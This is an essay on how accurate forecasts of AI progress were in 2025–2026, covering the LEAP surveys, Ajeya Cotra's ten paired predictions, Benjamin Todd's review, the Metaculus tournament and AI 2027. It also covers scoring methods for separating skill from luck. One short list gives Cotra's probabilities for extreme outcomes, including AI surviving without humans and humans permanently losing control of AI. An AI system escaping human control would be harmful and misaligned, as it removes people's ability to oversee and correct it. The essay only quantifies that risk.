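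Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

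The public's median was therefore too low before the survey had closed. Measured in doublings, the new model had covered 89% of the rise that the median expert expected by December. Unlike o3, Mythos Preview didn't divide the respondents into useful groups, because METR published its figure only a few days before the deadline. Most respondents had started from an outdated record, much as respondents to the 2025 survey had with revenue.

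Taken together, the experts' median forecasts also imply a sudden slowdown. Their median for 2026 implies 1.2 doublings in about eight months, but they did not expect the horizon to reach eight hours, another 1.2 doublings, until 2030. The two medians may come from different people, but forecasts like these will be too low if progress continues at the same pace. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, two years sooner than the experts, although they had been the more cautious group in the XPT.

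### Cotra's ten predictions

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for the new year. They included ten tasks in five pairs. In each pair she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by 31 December and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She scored them early on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol models:

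| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (20%) | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
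| Game design | Make a decent two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

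Several of these verdicts needed judgement. Fable thought an AI had probably organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She counted the journal paper as done until people objected that AI agents could not yet explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she did not give an unqualified yes.

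The paired questions provide fewer than ten independent tests. An AI that can make a festival film can almost certainly make a four-minute video, and Cotra admitted that she had set those two thresholds too close together. If success on the harder task always implies success on the easier one, a pair has three possible results: AI does neither task (20%), only the easier one (60%) or both (20%). The correlation between the two outcomes is then (0.20 − 0.80 × 0.20)/0.16, or 0.25. Two such questions provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and all ten provide as much as 8.

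Links between subjects could reduce the number much further. If the average correlation between tasks in different subjects is 0.2, which is only a guess, the effective number is 3.5. The results were too uneven to have a single common cause, since the models that were solving famous problems were still far from being able to organise a wedding.

The lead in mathematics is also weaker evidence against Cotra's forecasts than it looks. She expected AI to manage about one of the five harder tasks. If the subjects were independent, there was a 67% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) that AI would manage both tasks in at least one subject. By August it had managed about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, close to the four easier tasks and one harder task she expected by December. Her forecasts look slow mainly because AI had got this far with more than four months left in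 the year.

Her numerical forecast of software skills was further off. Her median for the longest time horizon at 50% success was 24 hours, up from 4 hours and 49 minutes in January, and by early March she thought it was clearly too low. She had put about a 20% chance on more than 40 hours, while Manifold's traders put it at 72% in February.

Cotra had also put probabilities on four extreme outcomes in 2026:

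- AI could do nearly all AI research without people (10%).
- AI could outperform the top human expert in every field (5%).
- AI could survive and grow without humans (2.5%).
- Humans would permanently lose control of AI (0.5%).

In August, she wrote that she shouldn't "mechanically" raise these because easier milestones had come early. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

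The first reason is more convincing, because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it, whereas much of research consists of deciding what is worth trying. The second reason presumably means that she might otherwise have lowered her odds, and the fast results removed an argument for caution. That is sensible, but it depends on how much weight she had given her critics.

The four extreme forecasts are also nearly a single forecast. Cotra thought that if any of the other three happened, it would most likely be because AI had automated AI research earlier in the year. If none of the four happens by 31 December, that will barely favour a sceptic who gave automation 1% over Cotra, who gave it 10%, since the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 (0.99/0.90).

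### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, looked at AI progress more broadly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared the expectations of superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what had happened since early 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

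| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
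| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were bolder than most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast LiveCodeBench Pro scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed, about five years early. Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, when the record was far below the 40% it reached by December. In January 2026, Cotra forecast about 80% on the same tiers, so most of the difference between their forecasts may come from Cotra answering five months later.

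The Millennium Prize problems are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though validating the result could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and had thought that finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

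Experts had answered a similar question, which also counted substantial help from AI, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted from 18 August to 15 September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the median expert's probability at 60% by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that gives about 9% by the end of 2027, close to Todd's 7%. The same belief therefore gets a good Brier score of 0.16 on the 2040 question but a very poor 0.83 on a 2027 one.

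Some of the misses in Todd's table share a cause. He attributes many of his own to uncertainty about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. Nobody could be sure in early 2025, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so anyone who did the same would have been too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon.

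Revenue and use at work look like a second development. In the 2025 survey, the median benchmark forecasts were about right while revenue was almost twice the median forecast, so revenue can exceed forecasts even when benchmark scores do not. The move from problems with known answers to open problems is probably a third. The six questions therefore reflect about three developments, which are related because better models help with all of them. If the correlation between each pair were 0.3, the three would provide as much evidence as about two independent surprises.

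Todd's method is also more likely to find forecasts that were too low than ones that were too high. Many of his questions, like Cotra's, have deadlines at the end of December or later, and until then only low forecasts can be proved wrong. For example, the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 had already proved too low by July. Todd acknowledges that his own median of $225 billion may prove too high, but it was too early in October to tell.

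Most forecasters had predicted no large effects on economic growth or employment by this point, and Todd agrees that there have been none. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that its measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

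## Separating skill from luck across the cases

Minerva, GPT-4, o3, the Olympiad gold medal and the mathematics results of 2026 became well-known tests of forecasting because AI did something unexpected. Years without such surprises don't get the same attention. Judging forecasters only on breakthroughs makes the cautious ones look worse than they were, even if their forecasts were as good as possible.

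*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with three forecasters and 10,000 simulated outcomes. The first forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and the second knows only the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 standard deviations to the best possible forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
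|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's average error is about four times the best forecaster's, but the extremist scores better on the highest outcomes. Very high outcomes usually involve some luck, which forecasters can't honestly include in their forecasts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how, as a result, even well-calibrated forecasts appear to have been too moderate when people check only the extreme events.

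A correct prediction of a rare success may even be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) derived this result from a model of forecasting and found data consistent with it in two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make such predictions. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's wave of mathematical results. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but we can't tell from one success whether he judged AI's prospects in mathematics well or expects a lot from AI in general.

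### A tournament without a famous breakthrough

A fairer check uses questions that someone chose before knowing what would happen. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI for the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which offered prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators such as share prices.

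Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, by an amount that chance could easily explain. The tendency to underestimate benchmarks therefore appears even in questions that nobody chose for their surprising results, but it doesn't extend to everything connected with AI.

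Many of the errors in the benchmark forecasts were small. For January 2022, the median forecast for ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, was 86.9%, which was 1.4 percentage points below the actual record of 88.3%. The Hypermind crowd's error on MATH five months later was more than 25 times as large.

Prieto's significance tests treat the questions as independent, which makes the difference between subjects look more certain than it is. The 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 benchmarks, most of them at two or three dates. On average, the results fell at the 63rd percentile of the forecasts. If the questions were independent, chance would produce an average that far from the 50th percentile about 1% of the time. If the questions about each benchmark are counted as one, that probability rises to about 12%, and any links between benchmarks would raise it further.

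Prieto saw no obvious common cause behind the largest misses, and none came from a record-breaking paper published just before a deadline. Some misses still came in groups. A rise in the price of graphics chips after the pandemic spoiled two forecasts of how much performance a dollar would buy, and the fall in technology shares in 2022 spoiled two forecasts of market values. Growth in publications also slowed, and 15 of the 17 questions about paper counts resolved below the median forecast. No one became famous for foreseeing these shared surprises, which went in the opposite direction from a breakthrough.

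They are also weak evidence that forecasters overrate AI itself. Prieto points out that the supercomputers in the questions mostly ran scientific simulations, and that the number of papers over a few months may depend on when conferences take place.

### A scenario that was too fast

*AI 2027* is another useful check because it was famous before anyone could know how accurate it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, got their figure of 65% of the predicted pace by comparing how fast each quantity grew in 2025 with how fast the scenario predicted it would grow.

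In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, while averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the second method because it keeps computing power from dominating the result. Averaging by category is also a reasonable way to handle linked questions.

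In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the grade, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the actual result fell far short. Even at the higher estimate, the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, in a period when most of the forecasts Todd reviewed were too slow.

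### The cases side by side

| Case | Questions settled | Releases behind them | Time from forecast to release | Did all forecasters have the same information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, 2022 | 2 | 2 (Chinchilla and Minerva) | 6 and 9 months | Nearly, apart from some laboratory staff |
| Benchmark forecasts for 2023 | 2 | 1 (GPT-4, in two versions) | 7 to 10 months | No, OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022 |
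| XPT | 4 | At least 2 | Up to 33 months | No, many first answered without knowing about Minerva |
| 2025 survey | None at once, but o3 passed one early median | 1 (o3) | Up to 3 weeks for early respondents | No, about two-thirds could see o3's scores |
| Olympiad gold medal | 1 outcome, on several platforms | 2, announced two days apart | Up to 3½ years | No, company staff knew first |
| Mathematics in 2026 | Several, with others still open | Many, from at least 3 companies | Up to 10 months | No, companies tested models in private |

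These six cases contain fewer than six separate surprises. The Olympiad medal also settled one of the XPT's four questions, and GPT-4 had already raised scores on two of the XPT's benchmarks well above their 2022 levels. Systems from o3 onwards mostly built on one development: training models to reason at length before they answer. A cautious count might be two broad surprises, one about language models in 2022 and 2023 and one about reasoning models since late 2024.

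The last column limits what the rankings can show. The first case is the only one in which nearly all the forecasters had the same information, and most of them were wrong. In the other cases, a better score may reflect a later forecast or inside information from an employer. The time to release also varies too much to compare scores fairly between cases.

### Rankings that persist

Forecasters who are skilled rather than lucky should stay accurate over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the best-known success of this test, a tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015. By tracking accuracy over time, its organisers identified people who did much better than simple baselines. The organisers had the advantage of questions about many countries and subjects.

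AI forecasting has had too few separate contests to distinguish skill from luck. Among 400 equally skilled forecasters, about 40 will finish in the top tenth of one contest by luck, and about four will do so twice in a row. The expected number falls below one only after three contests. This calculation assumes that the contests are independent, but if AI progress beats expectations in all three, the same optimists will lead every time.

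Daniel Kokotajlo perhaps has the best claim to a lasting record. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. He later finished in the top tenth of the 2025 survey, even though he answered before o3.

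He predicted progress that was too slow on Diplomacy and too fast in *AI 2027*, so constant optimism can't explain his whole record. However, people remember the 2021 scenario because it did well, and they have forgotten many other predictions from that year. The article praising it also introduced his next scenario, so it wasn't a neutral assessment.

Other individual records are less consistent. Lifland did worse than the Hypermind crowd in 2021 by expecting too little progress, then expected too much in a scenario he co-wrote. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey after overestimating progress on most benchmarks, then underestimated progress in mathematics in 2026. Both may have improved, but their results could also reflect a change in how fast AI was advancing.

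Groups are even harder to follow. The XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters on AI, and Todd found the same in later forecasts. But in the 2026 LEAP survey, the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about time horizons. The groups' members also changed between studies, so a group that kept its rank might have done so with different people.

### Probability in the tails

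Forecasters who gave a breakthrough a realistic chance beforehand deserve credit, as long as their scores also count the breakthroughs that never came. Suppose one forecaster always gives a 10% chance to a very high score, and another always gives 1%. On the log score, the first loses about 0.1 relative to the second whenever the high score doesn't occur, and gains 2.3 whenever it does. The first forecaster does better overall if high scores occur on more than 4% of questions. Someone who looks only at breakthroughs would prefer the first forecaster even if high scores occurred on only 1% of questions.

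Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme values but still score every forecast. For a benchmark, an organiser could ask forecasters each year for the probabilities that the record score will pass 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, then add up the four Brier scores whatever the result. A forecaster who always predicts a big jump would then be penalised in every year without one.

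On this kind of evidence, some forecasters look better than others. Samotsvety gave a score like Minerva's a reasonable chance, at least by 2026, while the Hypermind crowd gave it almost no chance in 2022. A year later, Steinhardt's MMLU forecast covered both little progress and a large jump, and Hypermind's forecast again did not. These differences are more informative than the medians, because a median can be close to the result by chance.

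The Metaculus tournament suggests that overly narrow forecasts were a more general problem. About 15 of the 69 results fell outside the middle 90% of the forecast, when about seven should have. Most of these fell below that range, so raising every forecast would have made those misses worse, while wider distributions would have helped with surprises in both directions. But the 80% intervals for benchmarks in the 2025 survey already had about the right coverage, so not every forecast needed widening.

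### Reasons that proved correct

Steinhardt checked both the MATH score he had forecast and his reasons for expecting a high one, and a judge can do the same with an older forecast by Cotra. In 2020 she published a model that used the computing power needed to train transformative AI to estimate when it would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander later found that she had been close on the price of computing power and on how much companies would spend, in an assessment quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading.

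Cotra's large error was about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same result. Alexander puts her assumption at 30% a year and the true rate at 200%. Over five years, the first multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Her figure came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had said this was the part she was least sure of.

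Checking the inputs separately makes it possible to credit her for foreseeing the boom in data centres and to see what she needed to change. The assessment is still made in hindsight, and an input, like a forecast, can be right for the wrong reasons.

Examining the reasons behind a forecast can also expose a mistake before the outcome is known. The highest possible average score on RE-Bench, the research test in the 2025 survey, was estimated in the survey at about 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher scores. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit.

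A forecast can also be wrong when the reasons behind it are good. Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They expected high scores because programming suits reasoning models and because laboratories work hard to do well on that test. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right, and advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much because of the error. However, only a small minority of respondents explained their forecasts, so their reasons may not be typical.

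Arguments that lead to the same answer may be less independent than they look. In the August update, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three estimates of when AI would automate coding, based on coding speed-ups, company revenue and time horizons, had agreed "independently". But all three used the same larger model and relied on his own guesses. The update acknowledges that subconscious bias towards the forecasters' existing views may have affected their choice of numbers.

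### Questions the breakthrough did not touch

Someone who understands AI well should also do well on questions that a new model's test scores don't settle. The evidence for this is poor so far. Respondents to the 2025 survey were fairly accurate on benchmarks but underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. *AI 2027* predicted revenue well but made a similar mistake about public concern, which the AI Futures Project calls the scenario's biggest predictive error.

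Forecasting public opinion takes different knowledge from forecasting benchmarks, so these results don't show that success on benchmarks was luck. Questions the breakthrough didn't affect are most useful when they test the belief that made the forecaster right. If someone predicted a jump in mathematical ability because companies were spending more on training, a good question would be one about progress in another field that depends on the same spending.

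Some disagreements about AI hardly show up in benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores show about progress towards human-level AI. A correct MATH forecast would do little to settle this disagreement. Data on revenue or the share of work AI does would be more relevant.

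### Does repeated underestimation show a bias?

Forecasters underestimated language models in 2022, the Olympiad systems in 2025 and AI mathematics in 2026. Some people see this as a bias that forecasters could have corrected. Before the 2025 and 2026 misses, Cotra's *Language models surprised us* had already warned that more surprises might follow and urged experts to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

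Todd's account of his own errors supports this view, because he can name what he did wrong. He had expected progress to fall back towards its older, slower trend, and he had treated equal gains in percentage points as equally difficult. On an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, going from 2% to 4% is almost as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, while going from 10% to 12% is less than a third as big. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He also found that events company leaders had predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months, so even the optimists' errors were fairly regular.

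The opposing view is that these years were all part of one long trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, notes that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress has been remarkably regular in many technologies. A forecaster who misjudged the trend once, in 2021, would then be wrong year after year. The chance that results beat an unbiased forecaster's medians five years in a row is 3% if the yearly errors are independent, but 17% if they have a correlation of 0.5.

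Supporters of this view can also point to little-remembered predictions that failed in the other direction. In 2016, Grace's team asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged the answers "just right" overall. AI could write school essays by then but still could not fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters expected the record on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database searches, to reach 91.6% by February 2023, but it stayed at 87.8%.

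It matters most whether people made new forecasts between the surprises. One mistake about the trend can easily spoil four forecasts made on the same day in 2021, but it is a worse explanation for errors in new forecasts made each year. A well-calibrated forecaster who has seen last year's result has already allowed for it, so last year's error should not predict the direction of the next one.

The new forecasts tended to be too low, but the evidence for a bias is not decisive. Eight of the 11 benchmark forecasts were too low, counting the Hypermind medians for 2022, the Metaculus medians for 2023 and the survey medians for 2025. If the questions were independent, an unbiased crowd would have at least that many low forecasts about 11% of the time. With Hypermind's medians for 2023 instead of Metaculus's, nine of the 11 were too low, and the chance of at least that many falls to 3%. Two of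 the low forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right. Several more forecasts will probably prove too low when the 2026 questions close in December.

The direction of the errors is more helpful than their size. A record can jump by 40 points but can't fall, so the largest errors will usually be forecasts that were too low, even when the forecasters have no bias.

Forecasters can correct a bias only if what they learn from one surprise improves their next forecast. Hypermind's first two rounds provide a simple test. If someone in 2022 had measured the crowd's errors along the S-shaped curve and moved its next medians up by the same amount, the MMLU forecast for 2023 would have risen from 72.5% to 80.4%, much closer to the result of 86.4%. The MATH forecast would have risen from 64.1% to 93%, much further from the result of 69.6%, because the crowd had already corrected most of its error on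 that benchmark.

The evidence better supports specific corrections than a general expectation of faster progress. Forecasters in several of these contests seem to have stayed too close to the current record, and Todd's mistake about percentage points would have had a similar effect. Allowing for larger changes in the record, and measuring gains along the curve, would probably have helped in most years. Expecting faster progress everywhere would have worsened the forecasts for paper counts, public concern and SWE-bench Verified.

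*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These records would show whether the same people keep doing well after everyone has seen the latest model. They would be most useful if they also covered a year of disappointing AI progress, when a skilled forecaster could still do well but one who is always optimistic should do badly.
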